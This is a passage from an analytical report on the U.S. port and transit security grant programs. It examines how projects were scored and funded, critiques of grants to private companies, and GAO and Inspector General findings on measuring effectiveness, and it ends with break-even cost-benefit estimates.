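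Reviewers had little time. Each round drew more than 1,000 applications, and some local teams had four weeks to assess 100 or more. The national board had three weeks. The three executives above it had two days for the 452 projects in round three, or about two minutes per project over two eight-hour days. DHS also had no national list of critical infrastructure until 2004, so reviewers relied heavily on applicants' accounts of their own weaknesses.

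The scoring was also a problem because all six criteria counted equally. A project that rated only 2 on risk, need and risk reduction could still reach 18 points by scoring 4 on the other three. A well-written plan could therefore make up for a weak case for the project. Some applicants had started to hire professional grant writers, and some thought that well-written applications were winning funding over good projects.

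### Grants to private companies

In the first round, companies received a tenth of the money. By the third they received more than half:

| Round | Public bodies ($ million) | Companies ($ million) | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (2002) | 83.1 | 9.2 | 10% |
| Two (June 2003) | 111.6 | 57.5 | 34% |
| Three (December 2003) | 80.5 | 98.4 | 55% |
| Four (September 2004) | 43.2 | 6.3 | 13% |
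| Five (2005) | 133.8 | 8.2 | 6% |

The largest grant in round two, more than $13 million, went to the oil company Citgo for its refinery in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Sunoco, another oil company, won three grants totaling $2.7 million for its Philadelphia operations. Government Executive reported that TSA and the companies cited security in declining to give details of what the money would buy. Sean Moulton of OMB Watch, a group that monitored federal spending, argued that TSA could disclose that it was paying for cameras without revealing where they would go.

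DHS had no policy on when a company should get a grant. It didn't consider an applicant's income, require a match, or check whether a project was an ordinary cost of doing business. A TSA spokesman, Darrin Kayser, told Government Executive that most of the round-two grants did require companies to share costs, but the Inspector General found no such requirement. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because reviewers could give an applicant credit for cost sharing under the sixth criterion, but an applicant that offered none could still win a grant.

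Reviewers scored the company projects no worse than the others. In round three, 51 percent of company projects scored below average, compared with 53 percent of public bodies' projects. Excluding companies would therefore have done little to raise the average quality of the winners. The stronger objection to funding companies is that many of them should have paid for the work themselves.

For example, one company received more than $55,000 for identity badges, lighting and cameras at a site that stored liquefied petroleum gas. The month before the grant round opened, its parent company had agreed to sell its gas division, and it completed the sale for $119 million in August 2003. The Inspector General complained that the grant had improved the company's financial position. But $55,000 is less than 0.05 percent of the sale price, and the new owner would still have had the lights. It is more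 troubling that the site had no perimeter lighting before the grant, although the company described in its application what an attack there could do.

Other grants were so small that it is hard to believe they made a difference. One company received about $5,000 for an extra video monitor, and another received about $2,000 to control who entered its facility.

### Who should pay?

In testimony to a Senate committee (*Statement of Richard L. Skinner*, 2005), acting Inspector General Richard Skinner objected to grants for basic security that companies could afford and to projects aimed at theft rather than terrorism, but he didn't want to exclude companies altogether.

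Taxpayers for Common Sense called the grants "corporate welfare" and cited a newspaper investigation that had traced more than $30 million to foreign companies, including $5 million to Motiva Enterprises, which was half-owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Foreign ownership is a poor test of whether a grant was justified, though, because an explosion at an American terminal would kill the same people whoever owned it.

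A better argument for making companies pay is that they own the property and profit from it. Under the National Strategy for Homeland Security, companies were supposed to assess their own risks and invest in protecting their key assets. Private owners held an estimated 85 percent of the country's critical infrastructure, far more than the government could afford to protect. Tom Ridge, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said in April 2004, "We can't go around using public money for every private sector need."

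The case for giving private companies public money for security is that much of the damage from an attack on their property would fall on other people. In 1947 a ship carrying ammonium nitrate accidentally caught fire and exploded in Texas City, Texas, killing hundreds of people, setting a nearby chemical plant on fire and knocking people over in Galveston, 10 miles away. The ship's owner had reason to protect the ship, but much less reason to spend money protecting the town. *Achieving Greater Homeland Security* (2008) argues more generally that private security spending may be too low when an attack would cost society more than it would cost the owner.

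This shows that companies may spend too little, but not that taxpayers should make up the difference. In *Homeland Security*, testimony to Congress, Orszag (2004) agreed that companies' own incentives were too weak but opposed tax subsidies as a remedy. Unlike tax breaks, grants let officials choose the projects that most benefit the public, though in 2003 officials did not choose very carefully.

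The government can also require companies to improve their security. Stephen Flynn, a former Coast Guard commander at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Government Executive that the goal had to be uniformly enforced rules. Profit margins in shipping are small, so a port that raised its prices to pay for guards could lose business to one that didn't. Attackers would then look for the weakest port. A rule that applies to every port prevents this undercutting. Flynn also warned that the government didn't yet know what to require, because it had little experience of how ports work.

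The Coast Guard estimated that its rules under the Maritime Transportation Security Act would cost about 12,300 facilities and vessels $7.3 billion over ten years. By the time the rules took effect in July 2004, the argument was more about who should pay for complying with federal requirements than about whether companies would act.

In Marine Link's *Criticism of Port Security Grant Program 'Misses the Mark'* (2005), Kurt Nagle, president of the American Association of Port Authorities, said the program's biggest problem was a lack of money and argued that the federal government should pay more. The Port of Miami had spent an extra $6 million a year on security for three years, but had received only $4 million in grants in total and had postponed road improvements and other construction as a result. Nagle added that the grants only reimbursed ports for approved expenses. This rule gives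 some protection against fraud, but it doesn't prevent officials from approving projects that aren't worth doing.

His case is stronger for a public port authority than for a refinery. Businesses routinely pay for the fire precautions the law requires, and a security fence seems no different. The exception is work that goes beyond the legal minimum and mainly protects other people, but the $5,000 monitor doesn't qualify.

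The prospect of a grant may have delayed some security work. Susan Turner, who handled government relations for Nagle's association, told Government Executive that many ports were waiting for federal money before making improvements. She presented this as a reason for the grants, which let ports act sooner than they otherwise could. But if fewer than one in five applicants won, many of those ports never received the money they were waiting for.

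Companies were also reluctant to share information about their security weaknesses. Port officials told the Inspector General that companies feared losing a competitive advantage. Without this information, port authorities had difficulty building security systems for a whole port. The program was supposed to favor port-wide projects, but neither its guidance nor the reviewers' comments showed that it did. The Inspector General suggested giving preference to projects that companies and public bodies submitted together, which would have given companies a reason to share what they knew.

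### What changed after the 2005 review

DHS agreed with 11 of the 12 recommendations but rejected the one to set a minimum score and stop funding projects below Priority I. It denied that the program's design kept money from the highest priorities. It said that when national reviewers overruled local teams, they had considered factors the local teams hadn't, such as cost, schedule and staff qualifications. This explains why a project that local teams favored might not be funded, but it doesn't explain why the program would fund a project that both groups disliked.

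DHS had already excluded Fortune 500 companies from round four, which is one reason the companies' total fell so sharply. It let them back in for round five, the first round in which companies had to pay half the cost.

DHS made larger changes in round five, which the DHS Office of Inspector General examined in its February 2006 follow-up review. DHS limited the grants to 66 ports, divided them into four tiers by risk, and cut the scoring criteria from six to four. A project could earn up to 20 points for reducing the threat from bombs on small boats, underwater bombs and vehicle bombs on ferries, and up to 5 points each for fitting the port's security plan, meeting local priorities and being cost-effective.

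Reducing the national threats was therefore worth 20 of the 35 points, or 57 percent. But a contractor's formula then changed the weights:

Preliminary score = (2 × national threats) + 4 × (security plan + local priorities + cost-effectiveness)

A project can score up to 100 points, but only 40 of those are for addressing the national threats, so one that addressed none of them could still score 60.

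DHS funded 132 of the 543 proposed projects. Twenty of the funded projects had scored zero on the national threats, and they received $29.3 million, about a fifth of the money. Companies received only $4.2 million of this for 12 projects, while public bodies received about $25 million for the other eight.

The program also would not partially fund a project, so when the next one on the list cost more than the money left in its tier, officials skipped down until they found a cheaper one. In the second tier, they reached a project that ranked 374th overall. One applicant won $3,110 for portable generators to power a lighting system that DHS had rejected, although the local team had specifically advised against buying the generators without the lights.

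Local teams still scored very differently. Scores ranged from 9 to 30 in Houston and from 3 to 17 in New York-New Jersey, which was in the same risk tier. The Inspector General found nothing in the teams' comments to explain the gap.

The Inspector General again recommended a minimum score. DHS said it was still considering the idea, and argued that a mediocre project in a high-risk port might reduce more risk than a good one elsewhere. The Inspector General replied that the final scores already took port risk into account. But by the Inspector General's own description, the formula compared each port with the riskiest port in the same tier, so a top-tier port would get little or no credit for being riskier than a bottom-tier one. DHS's argument therefore had some merit, but it was a weak defense of projects that did not address the threats DHS had made its top priorities.

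The Inspector General found far fewer questionable grants to companies than before, better records of reviewers' reasons and a much clearer focus on high-risk ports. But the program still had no minimum score in 2024.

### GAO's 91 percent finding

In 2025, GAO reported a much more favorable figure, finding that 91 percent of the $690 million FEMA awarded from 2018 to 2024, or $629.3 million, went to projects that reviewers expected to reduce a key local vulnerability. Companies were also a smaller part of the program by then, and they and nonprofits together received 12 percent of the awards.

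A project counted toward the 91 percent if reviewers expected it to help at least "moderately" against one of the port's three main threats. That is an easier test than scoring 18 out of 30 in 2003. For example, a project might get 3 points out of 9, the 2026 mark for moderate help, for one local threat and none for the other two or for any national goal. It would count toward the 91 percent, but its effectiveness score under today's formula would be about 4 out of 100 if the three threats count equally.

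Some projects in the other 9 percent served national goals, and others were priorities for the local Captain of the Port, so they weren't necessarily a waste. The Coast Guard says that every project it recommends addresses a weakness it has identified, even if it isn't related to one of the three main threats.

The 2005 and 2025 figures can't be used to measure how much selection improved, because reviewers were answering different questions. In 2003, about 19 percent of the money went to projects with below-average scores. From 2018 to 2024, about 9 percent went to projects that reviewers didn't expect to help much against a main local threat.

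Both figures are also based on scores that reviewers gave before the award. A grant for cameras that a port never used would still count toward the 91 percent, and some of the 258 projects that scored badly in 2003 may have turned out well.

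## Did the agencies measure whether the grants worked?

For most of the two programs' history, the agencies did not measure whether the grants worked. FEMA has tracked how quickly it processes grants, and DHS counts the training events and exercises the grants pay for. FEMA has had much more trouble showing that a port became harder to attack. In 2014 it told GAO that it lacked the resources to measure this every year. It has since begun introducing a tool meant to do so.

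### Early warnings

In 2006 the DHS Inspector General wrote that measuring the Port program's impact was an important challenge for the department. The grants had raised the general level of preparedness, but it wasn't clear that DHS knew how much they had reduced risk. At about the same time, GAO devoted a chapter of a report on risk management to making the program more accountable.

GAO found a similar gap in the Transit program in 2009. FEMA had started work on measures for its grant programs in general, but neither FEMA nor TSA had a plan or timetable for measuring the Transit program's effectiveness. Transit agencies had spent only about 3 percent of their grant money by then, so there were few finished projects to evaluate. But it was a good time to record how secure each system was, because that baseline can't be measured after cameras and other improvements are installed.

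In January 2010 FEMA formed a task force, which proposed 11 performance measures for the port grants. FEMA had baseline data for two of them and needed to collect more data for another three. The other six needed more refinement or coordination with other agencies. In December 2010 FEMA moved the work on measures from its grants office to a division that specialized in assessment. The staff there had to learn about the program, and a new director arrived in March 2011. By July they were considering different measures. GAO reported that in October FEMA was still reviewing their drafts and had no schedule for putting any into use.

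FEMA finished eight measures in July 2011, but they tracked how it administered the grants. They included the share of grant money released within 300 days, the share of awards processed within 150 days, and the share of grants closed out within 120 days of their end date. These were worth tracking because the program had been so slow to pay, but FEMA could have met every target even if the projects it funded were useless.

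By then it had awarded nearly $1.7 billion in port grants since 2006. GAO wrote that draw-downs had become the "de facto yardstick" for port security because there was no other measure, although they don't reliably show even how much work ports have finished.

### What happened to the recommendations

GAO made seven recommendations about the Transit program in 2009 and four about the Port program in 2011. It has closed all 11, ten of them as implemented:

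| Recommendation | What FEMA, TSA or DHS did | Final status |
|---|---|---|
| **Transit, 2009** | | |
| Include vulnerability in the risk model | Added a vulnerability component in 2012 | Implemented |
| Define the roles of TSA and FEMA | Signed an agreement | Implemented |
| Plan how to monitor projects once they are in place | Began screening all open grants every year | Implemented |
| Track grants until a new computer system is ready | Shared spreadsheets and project lists, documented in 2016 | Implemented |
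| Plan how to measure effectiveness | Adopted measures based on TSA's training ratings | Implemented |
| Set a time frame for revising environmental rules | Finished a general environmental assessment in 2010 | Implemented |
| Tell agencies when money will be available | Set targets for environmental reviews | Implemented |
| **Port, 2011** | | |
| Make the vulnerability score reflect security improvements | Decided in 2014 that this wasn't achievable | **Not implemented** |
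| Use the most precise data available in the meantime | Added data on high-risk ships and better port locations | Implemented |
| Speed up decisions on cost-share waivers | Removed 6 of the 22 steps in 2012 | Implemented |
| Set a timetable for measuring effectiveness | Adopted measures of administration and spending | Implemented |

This looks like a good record, but the two recommendations on effectiveness led to much less than their titles suggest.

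For transit, FEMA and TSA based their new measures on TSA's security reviews, which rate an agency's training as green, yellow or red. They said they would track how many gaps agencies closed. The ratings are a better measure than a count of courses, because they come from outside the agency and describe the state of its training program. But training and exercises together received only 7 percent of transit grant money from 2015 to 2021, and a training rating can't show whether cameras worked or police patrols deterred anyone. An agency could also improve its rating with its own money, so a better rating would not necessarily be a result of the grant.

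For ports, FEMA had adopted more administrative measures by February 2014 and had begun collecting data on what percentage of grant money built new capabilities and what percentage sustained existing ones. GAO accepted this as evidence of commitment and closed the recommendation. However, money spent on a new patrol boat counts toward the first percentage even if the boat is never used.

GAO set a fairly low standard. It had asked for a timetable for introducing measures of effectiveness, and it closed the recommendation even though there was still no measure that could show whether any port was safer.

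The monitoring recommendation had a similar result. GAO had suggested that TSA's inspectors could help check whether finished transit projects met the program's security requirements. Under the system FEMA developed in 2013, its own staff screen each open grant for warning signs and follow up on the worst cases with desk reviews and site visits. This should catch projects that are late or badly managed. But it covers only open grants, and many recipients finish near the end of the grant period, so FEMA may stop monitoring a project soon after its equipment enters service.

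### Why new cameras didn't lower a port's risk score

FEMA already calculated a vulnerability score for every port area in its risk model. If that score had fallen when security improved, it could have served as a rough measure of results. In 2011, however, FEMA based it on four counts:

- average daily ferry passengers
- cruise passengers who boarded at the port each year
- foreign-flagged ships arriving from foreign ports
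- the volume of hazardous materials passing through, multiplied by the population within five miles

To explain the problem, GAO gave the example of a ferry system that installs cameras. The cameras should make an attack less likely to succeed, but if the number of passengers stays the same, so does the score. The port could lower that part of its score only by carrying fewer people. If the cameras made passengers feel safer and more people took the ferry, the port would be scored as more vulnerable.

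This affected both the distribution of money and the evidence about results. Suppose grants cut the real chance of a successful attack on a port from 80 to 60 percent. The port's risk would fall by a quarter, but FEMA's model would show no change. FEMA would keep sending money there as if the risk had not fallen, and nobody could use the model to show that the earlier grants had worked.

The one partial exception was that FEMA's model also used results from the Coast Guard's Maritime Security Risk Analysis Model, which assesses individual sites such as ferry terminals and chemical plants. The Coast Guard updates its model every year, so the model could reflect some improvements at those sites. But it wasn't designed to evaluate a project that protects many sites at once, such as a port-wide radio system.

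FEMA improved the data in its model in 2012. It added a count of ships that the Coast Guard considered high-risk and began to define each port by several locations instead of one point, which gave a better estimate of how many people lived near hazardous cargo. These changes helped FEMA identify dangerous ports but did not help it detect improvements in their security.

The current model has the same flaw. The inputs that GAO described in 2025 still measure how busy and exposed a port is, and installing cameras at a terminal doesn't make it less crowded. Security spending cannot reduce the 40 percent baseline either.

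The Transit program did better. Its 2012 model gave vulnerability a weight of 20 percent, split equally between two measures. One was the average of TSA's ratings in five areas of an agency's security program. The other covered nationally critical stations, tunnels and similar assets, including how far the agency had fixed their known weaknesses. GAO verified the new component and called the model a step forward because it reflected improvements whether or not a grant had paid for them. By 2021 FEMA had changed the weights, but ratings of this kind still made up 17.5 percent of an agency's risk score.

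GAO noted approvingly that FEMA could now justify giving less money to an agency that had become less vulnerable. But reducing the money also penalizes agencies for becoming safer. FEMA could avoid this by keeping vulnerability measurements out of the funding formula and using them only to judge the program. GAO's port recommendation tied measuring vulnerability to changing the formula, so when FEMA decided it couldn't change the formula, it also lost a way to measure results.

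### The 2026 performance measures

DHS lists six performance measures for the 2026 port grants. The first two are worded as outcomes, and the rest are outputs:

| What DHS will count | Type |
|---|---|
| Organizations "achieving" reductions in cybersecurity vulnerability | Claimed outcome |
| Organizations "achieving" reductions in the vulnerability of soft targets and crowded places | Claimed outcome |
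| Organizations "achieving" projects that improve maritime domain awareness (knowing what is happening on the water) | Output |
| Maritime security training events each year | Output |
| Exercises | Output |
| Training courses on emerging threats, such as small drones | Output |

The third measure tracks whether organizations completed their projects, although it too is worded like an outcome. The last measure also overlaps with the fourth, since a course on drones is presumably a maritime security training event.

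DHS sets no numerical targets for its measures and says that they apply "on a case-by-case basis". Of the five national priorities that earn a project a 20 percent bonus in 2026, only cybersecurity and the protection of crowded places have their own measures. DHS lists none for election security, immigration enforcement, or its task forces and intelligence centers.

The two claimed outcomes depend on what DHS means by a reduction. It doesn't say what level of vulnerability an organization should start from, how to measure it, or who decides that it has fallen. Suppose a port authority uses a grant to replace its login software. It might count as achieving a reduction because:

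1. it installed the software
2. it reported that its systems were now more secure
3. an outside tester broke into its network before the project and failed afterwards

Only the third would be good evidence of an outcome. The first is an output labeled as an outcome, and the second relies on the recipient's opinion of its own project.

A port's count of known cybersecurity weaknesses is a useful baseline only if the port uses the same kind of test before and after a grant. DHS lets ports spend grants on assessments that look for weaknesses in their systems. A port that knew of 5 weaknesses before its grant might find 40 with a better assessment, then fix 20. Its systems would be safer, but it would have 20 known weaknesses, four times as many as before. A port that never tested its systems would appear to be doing better because it would have no known weaknesses.

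DHS requires recipients to report on their projects, but not to provide measurements from before and after. Twice a year, recipients describe the project's status, what they have spent and anything that might delay completion. At the end, they submit a list of accomplishments and a "qualitative narrative summary" of their impact. For a 2026 grant that runs to the end of August 2029, the final report is due in late December 2029. If a port installs its cameras in the last few months of the grant, it will have little experience with them to describe.

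DHS can also require recipients to take part in a formal evaluation, with interviews, site visits and access to records. This could produce much better evidence, but the requirement ends with the grant period. After that, participation is voluntary and recipients can't charge the cost to the grant. For equipment that should last 10 or 15 years, the requirement doesn't cover most of the time when the equipment could prove useful or break down.

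The lack of a standard also gives FEMA more discretion over existing grants. Under the 2026 terms, FEMA may end an award if it decides that one of the objectives is "ineffective at achieving program goals". A recipient would find it hard to dispute that decision without an agreed measure of effectiveness.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Port Security Grant Program*, an entry in the federal government's online inventory of programs, gives a different list of eight measures, all of them outputs or activities. They include equipment put into service, risk assessments completed, emergency plans written, exercises held, and state and local partners trained. Counting equipment in service is stricter than counting purchases, because it excludes equipment that has been bought but isn't yet in use. The list also includes reports written after exercises and real emergencies. Those reports could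 contain useful evidence of what worked, but the measure only covers whether they were written.

### The Port Risk Assessment Methodology

FEMA's main attempt to improve its measurement is a tool called the Port Risk Assessment Methodology, or Port-RAM. In September 2025 GAO reported that FEMA was introducing it to measure how much risk the grants remove. Port users supply information about their port, and the tool uses this to produce a baseline level of risk and a visual display of the port's assets and dangers. FEMA expects users to update the information every year with changes in facilities, infrastructure and threats.

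FEMA told GAO that measuring the effect of security investments can be difficult, but that it needs such a measure to demonstrate the program's impact. This is a significant change from 2014, when FEMA had given up on including completed projects in the vulnerability score.

Port-RAM was still voluntary in June 2026. DHS said that FEMA had spent several years developing and testing it with the Coast Guard and port authorities. It also said that "many" potential applicants had completed the process and offered help to those that hadn't, but it didn't say how many ports had finished. It recommended that an organization responsible for the whole port take the lead. DHS doesn't require a Port-RAM baseline from applicants, and it doesn't use the tool to define its two vulnerability measures, though doing so would be an obvious way to give them some meaning.

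A voluntary tool will probably miss some of the ports most useful for comparison. About 50 port areas received no grants from 2018 to 2024, and they have little reason to spend time on an assessment meant to support grant applications. Without their assessments, it is harder to tell whether risk fell faster in ports that received grants.

The ports that supply the information also have a stake in the results. DHS says ports may use the assessments to justify future grant requests, so they have a reason to describe their risks as serious. After a grant, they have a reason to report that it helped. Overstating the risk before a grant and the improvement after it would both make the program look more effective than it was. A port could do this without lying, because it has to make many judgments about how likely an attack is to succeed. TSA's reviews of transit agencies are more trustworthy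 in this respect because a federal inspector makes the judgment.

A third difficulty is separating the effect of the grants from everything else that changes in a port. Take the invented port from the first section, where new cameras cut the expected loss from $200,000 a year to $160,000. But suppose a new cruise terminal opens in the same year and raises the damage from a successful attack from $400 million to $500 million:

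| | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Damage | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | $400 million | $200,000 |
| After | 1 in 1,000 | 40% | $500 million | $200,000 |

The total is unchanged, so the cameras would appear to have done nothing, even though the expected loss would have risen to $250,000 without them. If the terminal had closed instead, the port's risk would have fallen and the cameras might have received credit for it. To avoid both errors, FEMA would have to compare vulnerability separately and record which changes the grants paid for.

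Even then, a fall in vulnerability wouldn't show that the grant caused it, because the port might have bought the cameras anyway. But a reliable record of which ports became less vulnerable would be much better than a count of training events.

### Were there good reasons for the delay?

FEMA told GAO in 2014 that it left security improvements out of the port model mainly because it lacked the resources to measure reduced vulnerability at every port each year, and because the Coast Guard's model couldn't analyze projects that benefited several sites.

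FEMA did lack resources. In fiscal 2011, 11 people there, including two supervisors, worked on the Port program, which had $235 million to give out. They were already struggling to process grants. But FEMA could have picked 20 ports at random and had someone assess them before and after their projects, rather than measuring every port every year. If Congress let FEMA use 1 percent of the program's 2026 budget for this, it would have $950,000, or $47,500 for each of 20 ports. Recipients can already spend up to 5 percent of a grant on managing it, which may include measuring its performance. For Galveston's cameras, that would be about $19,700, though this also has to cover the other paperwork.

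The objection about port-wide projects also has some merit. Response boats, which can serve a whole port, have received nearly a quarter of recent grant money. If the Coast Guard's model can't assess them properly, it misses a large part of the program.

But FEMA could measure their effects without that model. The program pays for exercises, which FEMA could use to time how long a boat takes to reach a ferry in trouble, or how long someone watching the cameras takes to notice an intruder. It could compare those times before and after a grant. Different projects would need different tests, and FEMA couldn't easily say whether five minutes saved by a boat was worth more than a stronger fence. That makes it hard to rank types of project, but it isn't a reason to avoid testing them.

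A more basic difficulty is that attacks are rare. Suppose that each of the 131 port areas faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attempted attack each year, and that half of all attempts succeed. The chance of a decade without a successful attack at any port would be 52 percent. If grants cut the success rate of attempts to 40 percent, that chance would rise to 59 percent. A decade without a successful attack would therefore be very weak evidence that the grants had worked, even if they had prevented a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

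This is a good reason not to judge the program by the number of attacks, but FEMA can stage as many attempts as it is willing to pay for. With the same success rates, about 390 independent trials before the grants and 390 afterwards, or about three per port area each time, would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Real attackers may be more skilled than the testers or try something the testers didn't think of, but the trials would still show whether guards notice a stranger at the fence.

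Secrecy is more of an obstacle to reporting results than to measuring them. Federal rules restrict the release of "Sensitive Security Information", which includes assessments of threats and weaknesses in transportation, because an attacker could use information such as a list of unguarded terminals. DHS treats every port investment justification as sensitive until the department has reviewed it, so outside researchers can't easily compare what a port promised with what it delivered.

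Government auditors don't have the same problem. GAO based its 91 percent finding on FEMA's scoring data, and it published separate percentages for eight named port areas without describing their weaknesses. GAO's 2011 audit also included a table of DHS figures for 11 port areas, labeled "Port A" to "Port K". FEMA could similarly report, for example, that intruders got past the guards in 50 percent of tests before the grants and 40 percent afterwards. Congress would learn a good deal about the program from such figures, which would reveal almost nothing about any particular port to an attacker.

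## What evidence is there that the grants reduced risk?

There is some evidence that port grants improved security in particular places, but neither FEMA nor its auditors have measured how much risk the grants removed overall. The most direct evidence comes from port users' own accounts. Outside researchers have mostly asked instead how many attacks this kind of spending would have to prevent to be worth its cost.

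### What port users reported

For its 2025 audit, GAO interviewed members of nine of the 43 port security committees, covering 32 of the 131 port areas. Port users from all nine said the grants had reduced risks at their ports, though they generally found it hard to say by how much.

The agreement among the people GAO interviewed is weaker evidence than it sounds, and their specific examples are more useful. GAO chose places that had won grants in most or all of the years it considered, and its interviewees included grant recipients, who had little reason to tell Congress's auditors that the money had made no difference. GAO also warned that the interviewees' views don't generalize to other ports.

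The example closest to a terrorist attack involved a person who dropped several pipe bombs from a bridge onto vessels. Port users said that grant-funded cameras and boats had helped them catch the bomber, and that 11 organizations had received grants for equipment that supported the investigation. The equipment didn't prevent those bombings, but it may have prevented more by the same person. The police might have caught the bomber without it, though perhaps later. Port users chose to mention this success, and GAO didn't count the incidents in which cameras missed something or a boat arrived too late.

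One port user documented a fall in intrusion attempts after a grant paid for a physical barrier. This is better evidence than an opinion, because someone counted real events before and after the project. But GAO doesn't give the numbers, and the barrier may not have caused the whole fall. Suppose a port normally has 20 attempts a year, then has 40 in a bad year and builds a barrier in response. If attempts go back to 20, the barrier will seem to have halved them even if it did nothing. Many intruders are presumably thieves or trespassers, and a barrier that discourages them might not stop a planned attack.

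Port users at four ports said that the Coast Guard's Maritime Security Risk Analysis Model had shown lower risk after certain projects. The model can register some improvements that FEMA's port scores miss, but its results depend on judgments about how vulnerable each site is. If Coast Guard staff expect new cameras to work, they will lower the vulnerability estimate, even if the cameras have a blind spot that nobody has noticed. A lower score is an informed estimate, probably more neutral than the recipient's own, but it doesn't come from testing the security measures.

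Others had noticed faster police responses and better views of the waterway during exercises. An exercise comes close to a real test because the organizers know exactly when the emergency began. But GAO doesn't report response times, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Even where security clearly improved, the port might have made the same improvement with its own money. Testing this requires comparing ports that won grants with similar ones that didn't, and GAO's audits don't include such a comparison.

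### TSA's reviews of transit agencies

TSA has better data for a study of transit, because its inspectors review many agencies using the same questions. Since 2006, they have completed more than 500 of these reviews on large systems, which together carry over 80 percent of the country's transit riders.

Inspectors score most items from 0 to 4. According to TSA's *Mass Transit and Passenger Rail (MT/PR) Assessments*, a 4 means that a security measure is in place, fully implemented and regularly checked. One item is whether the agency has a security plan that covers its staff, buildings and vehicles. Having a plan probably helps, but an agency could get the top score for its plan and still have a tunnel door that doesn't lock.

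TSA gives a "Gold Standard" award to agencies that score highly in every category. The trade magazine Mass Transit reported that five agencies had earned it in their 2014 reviews. Farbstein's *TSA Commends 16 Mass Transit and Rail Agencies for Highest Security Levels* later put the total since 2010 at 37. A running total of winners cannot fall, so it does not show whether the average agency has improved.

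A more informative evaluation would follow each agency's scores over time and compare grant recipients with other agencies. According to GAO, FEMA gave transit grants to 48 agencies from 2015 to 2021, while 117 to 120 were eligible each year, which leaves about 70 for comparison. But most of the money went to big rail systems, and a bus agency in a medium-sized city is a poor comparison for the New York subway. A low rating from TSA also raised an agency's risk score, which made a grant more likely. An agency that has had an unusually bad review tends to do better next time even without a grant, and an evaluator could mistake that improvement for the effect of the grant.

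TSA considered using its reviews to measure the Transit program, but GAO found in 2009 that TSA had not acted on the idea because it lacked resources. The measures FEMA and TSA later adopted used only the training ratings. In 2020 GAO found that TSA's inspection program for surface transportation still lacked performance targets for all its activities. One possible target was a yearly percentage increase in assessment scores, according to the trucking magazine Land Line. Such a target would help TSA judge its inspectors' work, but rising scores wouldn't show what the grants had contributed.

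Attack counts also don't show whether the grants reduced risk. GAO's 2023 audit cites a count of 20 fatal attacks on public surface transportation in the United States since 2016, half of them in 2020 and 2021. The Transit program gave out about $88 million a year throughout that period. The grants may have failed to prevent these attacks, or there might have been more attacks without the grants.

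### How many attacks would the grants have to prevent?

A break-even calculation avoids the need to know how many attacks the grants prevented. It shows how many they would have to prevent to be worth their cost:

Required cut in the yearly chance of an attack = yearly cost ÷ loss from one attack

DHS planned to award $95 million in port grants in 2026. If their only benefit is to make a $10 billion attack less likely, the program has to cut the yearly chance of that attack by at least 0.95 percentage points ($95 million divided by $10 billion) to be worth its cost. For example, if the chance would be 3 percent without the program, it has to be 2.05 percent or less with it. Equipment from earlier rounds counts toward this reduction, so the chance doesn't have to fall by another 0.95 points every year.

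Recipients also pay part of the cost. If they all paid the standard 25 percent match, the total would be about $127 million and the required cut would be 1.27 points. The actual total differs somewhat because the match varies, and it should also include the cost of reviewing applications and maintaining the equipment.

The required cut depends heavily on the size of the attack. Most of the losses in the next table come from *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014), by John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, who directs a research center on the reliability of infrastructure. The paper uses the same basic method.

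| Loss from one attack | Example | Federal money only: prevent one every | With the 25% match: prevent one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | 5 years | 4 years |
| $5 billion | London transit bombings, 2005 (a high estimate) | 53 years | 39 years |
| $10 billion | – | 105 years | 79 years |
| $200 billion | 11 September 2001 | 2,100 years | 1,600 years |
| $1 trillion | Nuclear bomb at a major port | 10,500 years | 7,900 years |

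The program looks like a bargain in the last row only if it can stop a nuclear bomb hidden in a shipping container, and patrol boats and cameras may do almost nothing to stop one. They are better suited to stopping attacks such as one on a crowded ferry, which would probably be closer in cost to the London bombings. To break even, the program would then need to prevent about one such attack every 40 to 50 years across all American ports. That seems possible, but there is no good evidence that the program prevents that many.

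The Transit program costs about $88 million a year and requires no matching funds. It would have to prevent one London-sized attack about every 57 years to break even.

The most the grants can achieve also depends on how likely attacks would be without them. If the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack on a port would be 5 percent, the grants have to prevent about a fifth of such attacks to justify the federal cost. At 2 percent, they have to prevent nearly half. At 0.5 percent, even preventing every such attack wouldn't justify the cost.

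FEMA's risk scores can't show which of these cases is closest to the truth, because they only rank ports against one another. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, criticize DHS for relying on relative risk in this way. They point out that New York may be more likely than Columbus, Ohio, to suffer a terrorist attack, but it is also more likely to be hit by a tsunami. The city would want to know how likely a tsunami actually is before spending heavily on defenses against it.

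### Does the case against counterterrorism spending apply to these grants?

Mueller and Stewart are best known for arguing that the United States has spent far too much on domestic counterterrorism. In their 2014 article, they estimate that yearly spending rose by about $75 billion in the decade after the 2001 attacks. They assume that older security measures and a more alert public would have reduced the risk by 45 percent without this increase, and that the new spending reduced it by another 50 percentage points. On those assumptions, the new spending would have to prevent 150 attacks the size of the Boston bombing every year, or 15 the size of the London bombings, to justify its cost.

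They consider this wildly implausible. By their count, 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or carrying out violence in the United States had come to light since September 2001, and the attacks had killed 19 people in 12 years. They accept that more plots would have succeeded without counterterrorism spending, but doubt that many would have caused $500 million in damage.

This doesn't show whether the port grants are worthwhile. The $75 billion is nearly 800 times the Port program's budget, and spending that is wasteful overall can still include some good programs. Mueller and Stewart themselves think reinforced cockpit doors on airliners are probably worth the cost.

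Mueller and Stewart's argument about diminishing returns is a bigger problem for the grants. Governments and businesses tend to adopt the most cost-effective measures first. They cite a study of shopping centers in which reporting suspicious packages, the cheapest measure, reduced risk by 60 percent, while searching bags at the entrances reduced it by only 15 percent. Ports already have the Coast Guard, local police and legally required security plans. If the FBI arrests a group before it reaches the waterfront, the port's new fence can't be credited with stopping the attack.

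The International Transport Forum's *Terrorism and International Transport*, which covers shipping as well as aviation, reports that transport security policies are often seen as too expensive and poorly assessed.

*The Challenge of Protecting Transit and Passenger Rail*, from the Mineta Transportation Institute, argues that strict cost-benefit analysis doesn't work for terrorism because the risk to any one person is so low that almost any security spending looks extravagant. It adds that even a failed attack can serve terrorists' purposes by causing public alarm and political reactions.

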